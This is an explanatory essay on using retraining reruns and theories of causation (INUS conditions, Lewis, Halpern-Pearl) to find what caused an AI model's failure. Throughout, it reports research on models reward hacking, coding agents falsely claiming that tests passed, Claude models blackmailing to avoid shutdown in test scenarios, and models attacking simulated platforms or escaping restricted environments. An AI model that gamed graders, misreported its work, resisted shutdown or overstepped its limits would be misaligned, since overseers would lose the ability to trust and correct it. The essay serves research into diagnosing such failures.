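# Sufficiency and actual causation when retraining reproduces an AI model failure

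## How investigators reproduce a model failure by retraining

Reproduction by retraining is a method for finding out why an AI model misbehaves. Developers use it because they can rarely identify the cause of a behavior by inspecting the finished model, which consists of billions of unlabeled numerical weights. Investigators pick a part of the model's training that they suspect, such as a reward or a dataset, train another model with it, and check whether the same misbehavior appears. If it does, they know that the suspected reward or dataset can cause the misbehavior, but they can easily overlook that they still need evidence that it did so in the model that failed.

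### Training stages and terms

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word or word fragment in a very large collection of documents, and it acquires most of its knowledge this way. This produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not yet behave like an assistant.

Supervised fine-tuning continues training on a far smaller set of example conversations, and the model learns to imitate the replies in them. People write some of these examples and earlier models write many of the rest, so a new model can learn habits from the transcripts of an older one.

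In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks instead of copying replies. It tries each task several times, a grader gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader can be a program that runs tests, a person, or a second language model with written instructions. Because training uses only the score to judge attempts, a model can learn to exploit a flaw in the grader instead of doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking.

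During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and can restart training from any of them. A number called the seed fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the examples. Changing only the seed still produces a slightly different model, so a small difference between two models may be due to chance. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes encountering this kind of noise with Claude Mythos 5 in a September 2026 assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems. It had trained one version with tasks that reward the model for accepting a legitimate obstacle, and another without them. The version without the tasks did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was no larger than the differences between earlier runs, and Anthropic released that version. The company now thinks that leaving the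 tasks out was a mistake.

### Counting the failure

The original run is the training that produced the failed model, and a rerun is any later training that tests a suspicion about it. Before starting a rerun, investigators need to describe the failure in a way that lets them count its occurrences.

Coding agents, which are models that edit files and run commands on a user's behalf, sometimes claim successes they did not have. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 real sessions, found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of them. But what counts as misrepresentation depends heavily on the judgment of whoever reads the transcript. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) uses a narrower definition that doesn't require guessing what the agent intended. The researchers give an agent a small code repository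 and a one-line instruction, then compare its final message with its command log. Among other things, they count runs in which the message claims that the tests pass but the log contains no test run.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) starts from cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted that it was inaccurate or unsupported. These cases are good examples but a poor basis for estimating how often agents make false reports, because they leave out every false report that no user caught. This limitation matters here because investigators judge a reproduction by comparing rates.

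Investigators also need enough runs to estimate the failure rate. In *Low-Cost Assays*, most of the fourteen agent configurations had no runs out of 12 in which they took a shortcut and reported the job as done. This result is only partly reassuring, because a model that fails 12% of the time would still have no failures in 12 runs about one time in five.

The choice of measure can determine whether an investigator finds anything to explain. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared reward-hacking versions of two OpenAI models, o3-mini and GPT-4o, with baselines that did not reward hack. Every model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, so an investigator relying on that score alone would have found no difference. Yet on the same test's prompts, an internal feature that the researchers link to a "toxic persona" was more active in the reward-hacking GPT-4o than in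 its baseline.

### From a suspect to a comparison

After measuring the failure rate, investigators name a suspected signal, which is the reward, grader or dataset that they think produced the failure. Training records can help them identify one. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company investigated why its models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company later noticed that an optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin". Its investigators then compared reinforcement learning outputs with and without creature words on the same tasks. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with creature words higher.

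A failure usually has several plausible causes. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines why Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail in fictional test scenarios, for example to avoid being shut down. The researchers began with three possible explanations. The training meant to shape the model's conduct might have accidentally rewarded such behavior; the behavior might have carried over from other training, such as the tasks that build capabilities; or the safety training might have had gaps, so that the model fell back on patterns from pretraining.

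Investigators next choose a starting model. The ideal choice is a checkpoint from the original run, saved just before the suspected signal was introduced. Investigators often settle for a smaller or newer model, and then have to check that it does not bring a problem of its own. Kutasov and colleagues mostly used Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 or their base models. They note that both had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so descriptions of the test could not have been in their pretraining data.

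How far the rerun departs from ordinary training also matters. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, an early proposal for deliberately training failures into models to study them, ranks such experiments by realism. In the least realistic, researchers explicitly train or prompt the model to misbehave, which shows that a model can behave this way. In more realistic experiments, they look for the behavior in training that resembles developers' usual practice, and in the most demanding, they look for it in training designed to prevent it.

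The investigators then train at least two models from the same start, one with the suspected signal and one without it, which is the control rerun. Kutasov and colleagues describe this as part of a process now standard at Anthropic. When investigators suspect one reinforcement-learning environment (a set of tasks with its grader), they train with and without it. In a variant, the second model is trained with the opposite signal instead of none. In a post on its alignment blog, OpenAI describes training two copies of one model on different sets of synthetic documents. In one set, the grader prefers some feature of the output and an opposing authority prefers the reverse, and in the other set the preferences are switched. The difference in how often the two copies produce the feature measures how strongly the model follows the grader's preference over the authority's.

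Without a control, investigators can credit a training change with too much of an improvement. Anthropic later went back to a checkpoint from midway through the reinforcement learning of Mythos 5 and compared two branches trained from it, the released model and one trained with more of the tasks that teach appropriate limits. It scored both for biased reasoning, meaning a tendency to explain away evidence that stands in the way of finishing the task, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). The shared checkpoint averaged about 5.2. The branch with the extra tasks averaged about 2.8, and someone who looked at that branch alone would have credited the extra tasks with the whole 2.4-point improvement. But the released model also improved, to about 4.1, so only the remaining 1.3 points can be due to differences between the branches. Perhaps not all of that is due to the extra tasks, since the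 released model's training also included a new penalty for needless clarifying questions.

Investigators have reproduced the failure when it appears in the rerun with the suspected signal and clearly less often, or not at all, in the control rerun.

### An invented example

This example and its numbers are invented. A company releases a coding assistant that sometimes reports the tests passed when it never ran them. Investigators sample tasks, check the assistant's final messages against the command logs, and find the false report in 12% of the tasks.

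Two parts of the original run look suspicious. Suspect R is a reinforcement learning grader that gives higher scores to confident reports. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* points out that an evaluator that credits a stated accomplishment without checking the records rewards the report instead of the work, and that training on its scores may reinforce unfaithful reporting. Suspect D is a set of 5,000 transcripts, written by an earlier model, that the company used in supervised fine-tuning. If the earlier model had the same habit, the new one could have picked it up by imitation.

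The investigators try R first. They train one model with R and without D, and a control with neither.

| Training | Grader R | Transcripts D | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | yes | yes | 12% |
| Rerun with R alone | yes | no | 11% |
| Control rerun | no | no | 1% |

This is a good reproduction. If each rate is based on 1,000 tasks, chance in the choice of tasks can shift a rate near 12% by about two percentage points either way. The rerun is therefore indistinguishable from the original on this measure, and the control is far from both. Testing on more tasks would not reveal variation between seeds, which requires more training runs. Someone on the team writes "R caused it" in the incident report, which is an understandable conclusion.

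### Two meanings of "R caused it"

Philosophers separate general causal claims, which are about kinds of things, from singular ones, which are about particular cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) gives "Drowsy driving causes crashes" as an example of a general claim and "The drought caused the famine" as an example of a singular one. In *Singular and General Causal Relations*, Glennan (2009) contrasts the general claim that heating butter causes it to melt with the singular claim that the heat he applied to the butter in his kitchen the previous evening caused it to melt.

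A general causal claim can be true when the matching claim about a particular event is false, and vice versa. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives examples of both. Drinking a quart of plutonium causes death, but it has never caused anyone's death because nobody has ever done it. In the other example, someone reaching for their cigarettes knocks over an ink bottle and stains the carpet. Reaching for the cigarettes caused this stain, although reaching for cigarettes does not cause carpet stains in general.

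For the coding assistant, the general claim is that graders like R can lead a model to report tests it never ran. The rerun and its control are direct evidence for that. The singular claim is that R helped cause the habit of false reports in the model the company released. The evidence for this claim is indirect, because the investigators observed R's effect in a different model. R was present in the original run, but so was D, and nobody has yet trained a model with D alone. The rerun showed that R can cause false reports, but whether that and R's presence in the original run are enough to conclude that it contributed there depends on what else could have produced the 12%.

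Anthropic kept the two claims apart when it wrote about its own incidents. It built a simplified simulation of an attack that OpenAI's agents had carried out on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. None of Anthropic's production models attacked the simulated platform, but a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 that the company had deliberately trained in environments that encourage reward hacking did so in 38% of runs. This result supports a general claim about what reward hacking in training can lead to. Anthropic's production models also differed from one another in a related test, which measured attempts to break out of a restricted computing environment. The company suspects that reward hacking is the main driver of those differences but says it has no confirmed root cause.

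The difference matters in practice because a company acts on the singular claim. If the incident report attributes the failure to R, the company removes R from the next training run and keeps the transcripts. If D was the actual cause, the next assistant will still report tests it never ran, and the company will have lost any benefit R provided and closed the investigation.

The goblin case is similar to this pattern. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. GPT-5.5 launched without the personality, but the mentions increased again. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause, and a search of its fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". OpenAI believes that the reward started the habit and that reusing model-written outputs as training data can spread it, so a reward and a set of transcripts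 were both possible causes, much as with R and D. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, and it reports no rerun that would separate their contributions.

Removing every suspected cause is a sensible precaution when there are few of them and the training can do without them, but it does not help when the cause is something the training lacked. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that their third candidate, the gap in safety training, was largely responsible for the blackmail. Nearly all of that training had consisted of ordinary chat, with no examples of a model using tools to act on its own. They argue against the other two candidates partly on the grounds that misaligned behavior became rarer during reinforcement learning even in their baseline rerun. That rerun used a smaller model and only environments aimed at harmlessness, so it is weaker evidence about spillover from capability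 training than about the safety rewards. If they are right about the gap, a team that blamed a faulty reward and deleted it would have left the gap in place.

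## What sufficiency means and what a successful reproduction shows

The investigators of the coding assistant found a false-report rate of 11% after training with grader R and 1% after training without it. R did not produce the false reports by itself, so this result does not show that R alone is sufficient for the failure. R scored a particular model's attempts at a particular set of tasks for a certain number of training steps, and chance influenced which attempts the model made. If the model had never made a confident claim, R would have had none to reward.

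### Sufficient together with what

A suspected signal is sufficient for a failure, under stated background conditions, if training runs that combine the signal with those conditions produce the failure or are likely to. The background conditions include the starting model, the mix of tasks, the length of training and the other rewards. Write S for the signal, B for the background conditions and F for the event that a training run ends in a model with the failure. Investigators then compare two probabilities:

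p₁ = P(F | S and B) and p₀ = P(F | B without S)

S is strictly sufficient under B if p₁ equals 1, and sufficient in the looser sense if p₁ is high. The control rerun is there to show that p₀ is clearly lower. (Statisticians use "probability of sufficiency" for a related but different quantity, which belongs with the question of necessity.)

Both probabilities concern training runs and are easy to confuse with failure rates on tasks. The 11% is the share of tasks on which one trained model gave a false report. To decide whether F occurred in a run, the investigators need a threshold, such as false reports in at least 5% of tasks. By that standard, F occurred in the rerun but not in the control, so the investigators have only one observation each for p₁ and p₀, however many tasks they test.

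### INUS conditions

The philosopher J. L. Mackie explained in *Causes and Conditions* (1965) how something can be a cause without being sufficient on its own. In his example, experts conclude that a short circuit caused a house fire. The short circuit was not necessary, because an overturned oil stove could also have set the house alight. It was not sufficient either, because the house would not have burned if there had been no flammable material nearby or if a sprinkler had been in the right place. But the short circuit, the flammable material and the lack of a sprinkler were sufficient together, and the other two would not have started this fire without the short circuit. Mackie calls such a factor an INUS condition, or an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of an *unnecessary* but *sufficient* condition.

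In Mackie's notation, A is an INUS condition of a result P if "(A and X) or Y" is necessary and sufficient for P, while neither A nor X is sufficient alone. X stands for the other factors that A needs, and Y for all the other ways P can come about. The word "necessary" in the acronym is slightly too strong, because something else might have taken A's place in the same combination. Mackie notes this, and *Mackie Remixed* (Strevens 2007) uses "non-redundant" instead when stating the later version of the theory.

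For the coding assistant, A is grader R. X includes a starting model that sometimes claims success without evidence, tasks on which such claims can earn a good score, enough training steps for the habit to grow, and no other reward that penalizes unsupported claims. Y covers every other route to false reports, possibly including the transcripts in D. The rerun, which had both A and X, produced the habit, and the control, which had only X, did not. This supports the claim that R is, in Mackie's phrase, "at least" an INUS condition of the failure. The comparison provides no information about Y, because the investigators left D out of both runs.

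The choice of control also determines which causal question the investigators answer. Mackie points out that "What causes influenza?" can mean either what distinguishes people who catch influenza from people who do not, or why only some of the people exposed to the virus fall ill. His term "causal field" refers to the set of cases that the cause is supposed to divide into those with the effect and those without it. If investigators train both models from a base model that already tends to overclaim, their causal field is training runs from such models. R may make a large difference in those runs and very little difference to a more careful model.

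Mackie's formula doesn't allow for chance, but training involves a lot of it. One solution is to count the random choices as part of X. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) found that repeating a training run with the same seed and computing configuration gave bit-for-bit identical results in all five attempts. With everything fixed, a signal can be strictly sufficient, but the claim covers only one training run and its exact copies. Investigators usually want a more general claim, so they leave the random choices out of X and estimate a probability.

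Mackie suggests that someone who says "A caused P" often makes four claims: A is at least an INUS condition of P; A was present; the other factors in X were present; and no sufficient combination without A was present. A successful reproduction supports the first claim. The company's training records establish that R was present, as the second requires. The fourth is doubtful because D was also present. The third is true only if the original run contained the conditions under which R produced the failure in the rerun, and how safely investigators can assume this depends on the kind of rerun they did.

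### From existence proof to original checkpoint

The weakest kind of positive result is an existence proof. Suppose the team took a small, openly available model and rewarded it only for writing "all tests pass". The model would probably learn to write this whether or not it had run any tests. This would prove that reward can teach a model to make false reports, but the company never trained its assistant that way. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* proposes measuring how far away a failure is by how much unrealistic steering researchers need to produce it. Researchers would start with enough steering to get the behavior and then gradually remove it. The paper also recommends charting how the likelihood of a failure changes with training factors, such as how often training rewarded the wrong behavior. In Mackie's terms, such a chart would show which versions of X are sufficient.

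By 2026, researchers were also classifying such deliberately flawed models, known as model organisms, by purpose. Worst-case model organisms are designed to be as hard as possible for a safety technique to handle. For example, researchers test methods for uncovering hidden abilities on a model that hides an ability unless the prompt contains a password. Constructed model organisms are trained directly to have the property of interest, using whatever training produces it. To make natural model organisms, researchers make a plausible change to a realistic training process and observe the result. Only natural model organisms are much help in explaining where a failure came from. A worst-case or constructed model may behave exactly like the failed one, but its developers chose the training to get that behavior, so how it was trained is weak evidence of what caused the original failure.

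A reproduction in a realistic pipeline is stronger evidence than an existence proof. The investigators use the developer's ordinary stages, tasks and graders, and the suspected signal is one component among many. If the failure appears, they have reason to think that R produces false reports under conditions like those in which the company trains its models.

The strongest reproduction starts from the original checkpoint and applies the signal for the same number of training steps, in the same share of tasks and with the same weight in the total reward. Few published experiments come close to this. Anthropic's comparison of two branches from a Mythos 5 checkpoint did start from the original weights, but it tested a remedy rather than a suspected cause. Feng and colleagues restored complete training states from the middle of reinforcement learning, including the optimizer and the random-number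 generators, and then varied only the randomness of the attempts that followed. They were studying chance rather than a suspected signal, but an investigation could use the same method.

The invented rerun is a reproduction in a realistic pipeline. It could not have started from the checkpoint just before R, because D came earlier, in supervised fine-tuning, and that checkpoint already contains whatever the model learned from D. The investigators had to go back to the base model and repeat the fine-tuning without D before applying R, so R acted on different weights than in the original run. A rerun from the original checkpoint would instead show what R adds to a model that has already learned from D.

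### Signals that work in one setting and fail in another

Experiments on reward hacking show how much depends on the background conditions. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to reward hack in the company's own coding environments also became misaligned on unrelated tests, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute had no access to Claude's weights or the details of its training, so they rebuilt the experiment with openly available models and tools and reported the results in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026).

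The researchers used two models from the Olmo 3 family and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family, ranging from 7 billion to 120 billion parameters. They trained the models with reinforcement learning on competitive programming problems whose grader had three loopholes. One let a program pass by exiting with a success code before the tests ran. In one version, the prompt described the loopholes and asked the model not to use them. In another, the prompt contained no hints, and the researchers instead trained the models beforehand on about 70,000 synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and blog posts, that described the loopholes. The controls went through the same reinforcement learning with the loopholes closed.

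With hints in the prompt, all four models learned to hack in most configurations. With documents alone, both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did. The same documents and loopholes were therefore enough for one model family but not the other, at least in the two seeds the researchers tried for each model. Misalignment was less consistent than hacking. In the four document-trained runs that learned to hack, a test named Frame Colleague accounted for most of the overall misalignment score.

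| Model and seed | Overall misalignment score | Frame Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, seed 1 | 12.8% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, seed 2 | 10.0% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 1 | 6.3% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 2 | 5.7% | 15% |

The larger model's overall scores were clearly above those of its control. The evidence for the smaller model is weaker despite its higher scores, because its control also drifted towards misalignment. When the researchers accidentally combined the documents with the hints, the largest GPT-OSS model's overall score fell significantly. They had also replaced the original test graders with a stricter one, after finding that the old ones counted confused or garbled answers as misaligned. This correction was sensible, but it may account for some of the difference from Anthropic's results.

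Golechha and colleagues offer several explanations for the weaker effect. With only three loopholes, a model may memorize them instead of acquiring a general tendency to cheat. Open models may also associate reward hacking less strongly with bad character than Claude does, or have a less stable sense of who they are. Each explanation involves a background condition that may have been present in Anthropic's experiment but absent from the replication. The replication did not test these explanations, so it narrows Anthropic's general claim without refuting it.

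Other researchers have trained GPT-OSS-120b and another open model, Kimi K2.5, with reinforcement learning alone, without documents or hints. Their coding tasks had a much wider variety of loopholes. Both models became frequent reward hackers, and some of the hacking carried over to unfamiliar tasks, but their scores on tests of broad misalignment stayed close to zero. Supervised fine-tuning on different data did make both models broadly misaligned. In these conditions, rewarding hacks was sufficient to produce more hacking but not broad misalignment. The difference from Anthropic's result may be due to the missing documents, the greater variety of loopholes, or too little training.

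Reward hacking causes broad misalignment only in some combinations with other factors, and researchers have not yet identified those factors. An investigator who knows only that reward hacking "causes" broad misalignment would therefore predict it in too many cases.

A more controlled experiment shows how the task mix and the length of training matter. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a training environment named CHERRL, in which they plant a known bias in the grader. One language model scores each answer for quality, and a second checks whether the answer has an irrelevant feature. The reward is

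reward = quality score + α × b

where b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is not, and α sets the size of the bonus. In the main experiments α was 0.5. The researchers tested four biases on two sets of tasks, one for following instructions (VerInstruct) and one for health questions (HealthBench). They trained the same small model, Qwen3-4B, in all eight cases. Six runs ended in reward hacking and two did not. The table gives the training step at which the researchers judged that hacking began.

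| Feature that earned the bonus | VerInstruct | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Specific words | 116 | 91 |
| Blessing phrases | no hacking | 68 |
| Praise of its own answer | 478 | 460 |
| A particular format | 301 | no hacking |

The bonus for blessing phrases produced the fastest hacking of all on health questions and none on instruction following, even though both used the same starting model and bonus size. An investigator who tried to reproduce a failure with the wrong set of tasks could easily rule out a grader that was responsible. Stopping too early can lead to the same mistake. At step 300, only three of the eight runs had started to hack, so an investigator who stopped then would have concluded that a bonus for self-praise was harmless.

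Wang and colleagues think that the two runs without hacking may have needed more steps, because the model rarely produced the rewarded features in those tasks. For the other six runs, they measured how often the feature accompanied good answers in the first 60 steps of training. Hacking began sooner when the two occurred together more often. A likely reason is that the quality score then also rewards the feature, making it common before the bonus has much effect. The pattern held when they varied α from 0.3 to 1.0, although hacking generally began earlier with a larger bonus.

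Grader R might work similarly. If confident reports usually accompany working code in the first weeks of training, the model will write more of them for good reasons, and R can then reinforce the unfounded ones too. With harder tasks, confident reports would accompany working code less often, and R might take far longer to produce the habit. However, Wang and colleagues had only six cases of hacking, all from one small model, so their finding is more useful as a reason to match the task mix than for predicting when a failure will appear.

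### Why one successful seed is weak evidence

Two training runs can end differently even if investigators match every condition they can control. The clearest evidence comes from Feng and colleagues, who studied whether a model admits that its attempt at a problem has failed, stays silent, or presents the attempt as a success. This behavior is very similar to the invented failure. In their main task, an arithmetic puzzle, the model had to reach a target number from four given numbers. They first taught a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to report its failures and then trained it with a reward for correct solutions only.

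They repeated this training 20 times. The resulting models each solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. The standard deviation of the admission rate was 3.9 times that of the solve rate. The models falsely claimed success in 9% to 28% of failed attempts. Across 19 retrainings of a larger model, with 7 billion parameters, that range was 2% to 59%. The gap between the invented rerun and its control would fit inside this wider range, although the invented percentages are shares of all tasks rather than of failed attempts.

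Feng and colleagues kept the seed and data order fixed and changed only how the computer split each batch of examples. This should make no mathematical difference, but it changes how the computer rounds numbers, and the share of admitted failures varied from 19% to 85% across six configurations. Starting from the original checkpoint does not remove this variation. In the most extreme of eight tests, ten continuations from the same saved state ended with rates between 11% and 88%. The spread was usually smaller, with a median standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

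The researchers attribute the instability to aspects of behavior that the reward neither encourages nor discourages. They taught the model to use the phrase "Thanks for the question" without any rule for when to use it, and after reinforcement learning its frequency ranged from 0% to 90% across runs. When a marker in the prompt determined whether the model should use the phrase, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end of training. This suggests that reruns with R should be fairly similar, because R directly rewards confident reports. The control reruns may vary more, since their training neither rewards nor penalizes how the model reports its work. Investigators with a limited budget may therefore learn more by training extra models without R than extra models with it.

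One pair of runs can establish little. Suppose that R makes no difference and that half of all training runs develop the habit by chance. The rerun with R will then show the habit, and the control will not, one time in four. The chance that three independent pairs all show that pattern is one in 64. One run also leaves p₁ very uncertain. After one success in one run, the 95% lower confidence limit for p₁ is only 5%. It rises to about 55% after five successes in five runs, and to about 74% after ten in ten.

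Ten runs of a large model are sometimes too expensive, and they may not be necessary. Feng and colleagues found no comparable spread in smaller experiments with the Gemma and Phi model families, and they do not claim that the spread is universal. In their main experiments, penalizing drift from the starting model on failed attempts roughly halved the spread in admitted failures. A developer who already knows how much a behavior varies between ordinary training runs can compare the effect of R with that variation. Without such a record, a developer who has seen a single success has more reason to do a second run than to draw a conclusion.

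### Whether the rerun contains the named signal

A rerun can reliably reproduce a failure and still mislead if the training code uses a different signal from the one in the report. A disputed example comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2025), which studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the reward imitates people's judgments of a model's answers. It reports that this training made the model better at convincing people who had a few minutes to check its answers, but no better at the task. It describes the training pipeline as standard and the effect as unintended.

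Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to build on this work and reran its code, as they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. One task was to answer a question about a long story by choosing between two answers and arguing for the choice. Their trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question, apparently because of how the code handled the story. The reward model, which scored the arguments, never received the story, so it could judge only whether an argument sounded plausible. The model in training received the story, but the code cut it off so early that 86% to 88% of the questions had become unanswerable, by GPT-4o's estimate, and on those questions the model could do little except guess and argue well.

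The critics then gave both models the whole story. This required a newer model that could read longer texts, and they also changed the prompts so that the model reasoned before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, so the model was earning higher rewards by answering correctly. In the original experiment, accuracy had stayed at about 50%.

This is strong evidence that the missing text prevented the model from learning the task, but weaker evidence about what caused the reward hacking. When the critics kept the new model and prompts but cut the story again, accuracy stayed close to chance, yet the hacking did not come back. The newer model or the new prompts must have been enough to remove it. This counts against the claim Chandna and colleagues make in their summary, that the missing information was entirely responsible for the hacking. They also tested only one of the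 original settings and did not repeat the study with human judges.

The original researchers defended their design in a reply printed in an earlier version of the critique. They wrote that they had made the reward flawed on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. They considered the deception of human judges unintended because they had neither instructed the model to deceive nor explicitly rewarded deception. They added that popular training software commonly shortens texts, and that developers with less computing power than the leading companies may well train this way. They accepted that people could disagree about which behavior counts as unintended.

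The two sides largely agree about what the code did but disagree about what to call it, and the name matters a great deal for sufficiency. The experiment is good evidence that a judge who cannot see the story, combined with a model that usually cannot see enough of it, can produce persuasive wrong answers. If investigators call the signal "human feedback", they will expect the result to carry over to developers whose reward models see the relevant text, but the experiment gives little reason to expect that. Investigators could make the same mistake with R. If the original grader read both the final message and the command log but the rerun's grader reads only the message, the investigators have tested a grader that is much easier to fool, even if both graders have the same name and written instructions.

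### What has to match the original run

Before investigators apply a finding of sufficiency to the original run, they need to compare the conditions of the two runs. If a condition differs, the reproduction can still be useful, but investigators have to show that the difference doesn't matter, ideally by varying that condition and checking that the failure still appears. Five conditions are worth checking.

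- Starting weights. In the UK experiment, the same documents and loopholes taught the Olmo models to hack and left the GPT-OSS models unaffected. If the original checkpoint is unavailable, or already contains the effect of another suspect, reproducing the failure from several different starting models is the next best option.
- Dose. The rerun needs about as many steps as the original run, the same share of affected tasks and the same weight for the suspected reward. A higher dose can produce a failure that the original dose would not have produced, and a lower dose can miss one. Golechha and colleagues name their own dose as a limitation, since they trained on the synthetic documents without mixing in any ordinary text.
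- Order of stages. A signal acts on whatever the earlier stages have left behind, and later stages can weaken or reinforce its effect. The UK replication used only a short course of instruction training before reinforcement learning and left out the stage that shapes a model's character, which may be one reason why its results differed from Anthropic's.
- Grader. The rerun should use the same grading model and instructions, show the grader the same information and give it the same kind of tasks to score. In CHERRL, changing only the tasks was enough to make a planted bias harmless within the length of training.
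- Exposure to accounts of the failure. A newer base model may have read about the original incident during pretraining, as Kutasov and colleagues recognized when they checked the dates of their models. Golechha and colleagues found that documents about reward hacking raised the misalignment scores of two of their four models before any reinforcement learning, although Anthropic had reported no such increase. A control rerun catches this effect if the exposure produces the failure by itself, because the control has read the same accounts. It does not catch a case in which the accounts tell the model about a trick and the suspected reward then reinforces it. The failure would appear only in the rerun with the signal, which would look like a clean reproduction, although the original model had never read about the trick and might not have discovered it.

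## What it takes for the signal to have caused the original failure

An investigator who writes "R caused it" after a successful rerun is relying on an argument with three premises:

1. Grader R produces false reports in the rerun.
2. R was present in the original run.
3. The model from the original run makes false reports.

The conclusion is that R caused the false reports in that model. The investigators have good evidence for all three premises, but none of them is about R's effect during the original run, and all three can be true even if R had no effect there.

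### Four histories that fit the same evidence

The original run could have gone in any of the following four ways, all invented, and the investigators would have obtained the same results.

R may never have affected the original model's weights. The configuration could have listed R, and R could have scored every attempt, but a bug could have dropped its scores before the software added up the total reward. The transcripts in D would then have produced the habit by themselves. If the investigators' newer code doesn't have the bug, R would have worked in the rerun. In this case, the second premise is true only in the sense that R was in the configuration, whereas the conclusion requires R to have acted on the model.

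Another possibility is that the software did use R's scores, but fine-tuning on D had already given the model the habit. Many reinforcement learning methods update a model based only on differences in score between attempts at the same task. After fine-tuning on D, all of the model's attempts at a given task ended with the same kind of report, which was false on about 12% of tasks. R scored these attempts equally, so the model learned nothing from R. Without D, the reports would have varied, and R would have reinforced the confident ones, as it did in the rerun. This is a case of preemption, in which one cause produces the effect before another potential cause can.

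R and D may also have overdetermined the habit, meaning that both processes ran to completion and either would have been enough alone. In this history, D left the model with a weak tendency to claim success without testing. The ordinary rewards for finishing tasks would have strengthened that tendency into a habit even without R, and R would have created the habit even without D. Most people would probably say that R contributed. But a reader of the incident report will take "R caused it" to mean that removing R would have prevented the failure, which is false.

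Finally, R may need a condition that held only in the rerun. Suppose R takes about 300 training steps to have a noticeable effect. The company stopped the original run after 200 steps, but the investigators trained for 400 to avoid missing a slow effect. The first premise is then true only of runs longer than the original, and D produced the original model's habit.

| Original run | Outcome without R | Outcome without D | Did R contribute? |
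|---|---|---|---|
| R's scores never counted | habit | no habit | no |
| D preempted R | habit | habit | no |
| R and D overdetermined the habit | habit | habit | disputed |
| R needed longer training | habit | no habit | no |

In all four histories, the model would have had the habit without R. In the preemption and overdetermination histories, leaving out D alone would not have prevented the habit either, so investigators cannot tell those two apart by asking what would have happened if the company had left out one suspect. They need a definition of an actual cause, meaning something that contributed to this particular failure in this model. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several definitions, which differ over what "contributed" means.

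### Lewis on dependence and preemption

The philosopher David Lewis published the best-known counterfactual theory of causation in 1973. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), its central idea is that one event causally depends on another if it would not have occurred without the other. Lewis keeps the past as it was until just before the imagined change. The failure therefore depends on R if it would not have occurred had training continued without R from the last checkpoint before R was introduced.

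By this test, the failure doesn't depend on R in any of the four histories, which seems right in at least three of them. But when D preempts R, D plainly produced the habit, yet the failure doesn't depend on D either, because R would have produced it otherwise.

Lewis knew of this problem and illustrated it with two assassins who both take aim at a dictator. The first fires and kills him, and the second, seeing her pull the trigger, holds back. The death doesn't depend on the first assassin's taking aim, since the second would otherwise have fired. Lewis's solution was to define causation as a chain of dependence. By the time the bullet is in the air, the second assassin has held back, so the death depends on the bullet, which in turn depends on the first assassin's taking aim. No such chain leads from the second assassin to the death.

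This solution fails when the backup remains ready until the effect occurs. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. If her rock had vanished in mid-air, Billy's would have shattered the bottle a moment later. The shattering doesn't depend on any step of Suzy's throw, so her throw is not a cause under the theory.

The coding assistant can have the same structure. Suppose that R can create the habit in less than half of the reinforcement learning. Then no checkpoint completes the chain from D to the failure. If investigators choose an early checkpoint as the middle link, the final failure doesn't depend on the habit at that checkpoint, because R would still have had time to create the habit afterward. If they choose a later one, the habit at that checkpoint doesn't depend on D, because R would have created it by then without D.

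Defining the failure by its exact rate would make almost everything in the training run a cause, because nearly any change to the run shifts the rate of false reports a little. Without D, for example, the rate would have been 11% instead of 12%, which would count as a different failure. Lewis rejected defining events this strictly as a general policy because it turns too many things into causes. If someone eats dinner before drinking poison and therefore dies more slowly, the dinner becomes a cause of death.

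### Halpern and Pearl on holding the rest of the run fixed

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl define actual causes with the help of a causal model, which consists of variables and of equations that give the value of each variable in terms of others. For the history in which D preempts R, let D and R be 1 if the original run included them and 0 if it did not. Let T be 1 if the model learned the habit from the transcripts, G be 1 if it learned the habit from the grader, and F be 1 if the finished model has the habit. Then:

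T = D

G = R and not T

F = T or G

In the original run D, R, T and F are 1, and G is 0.

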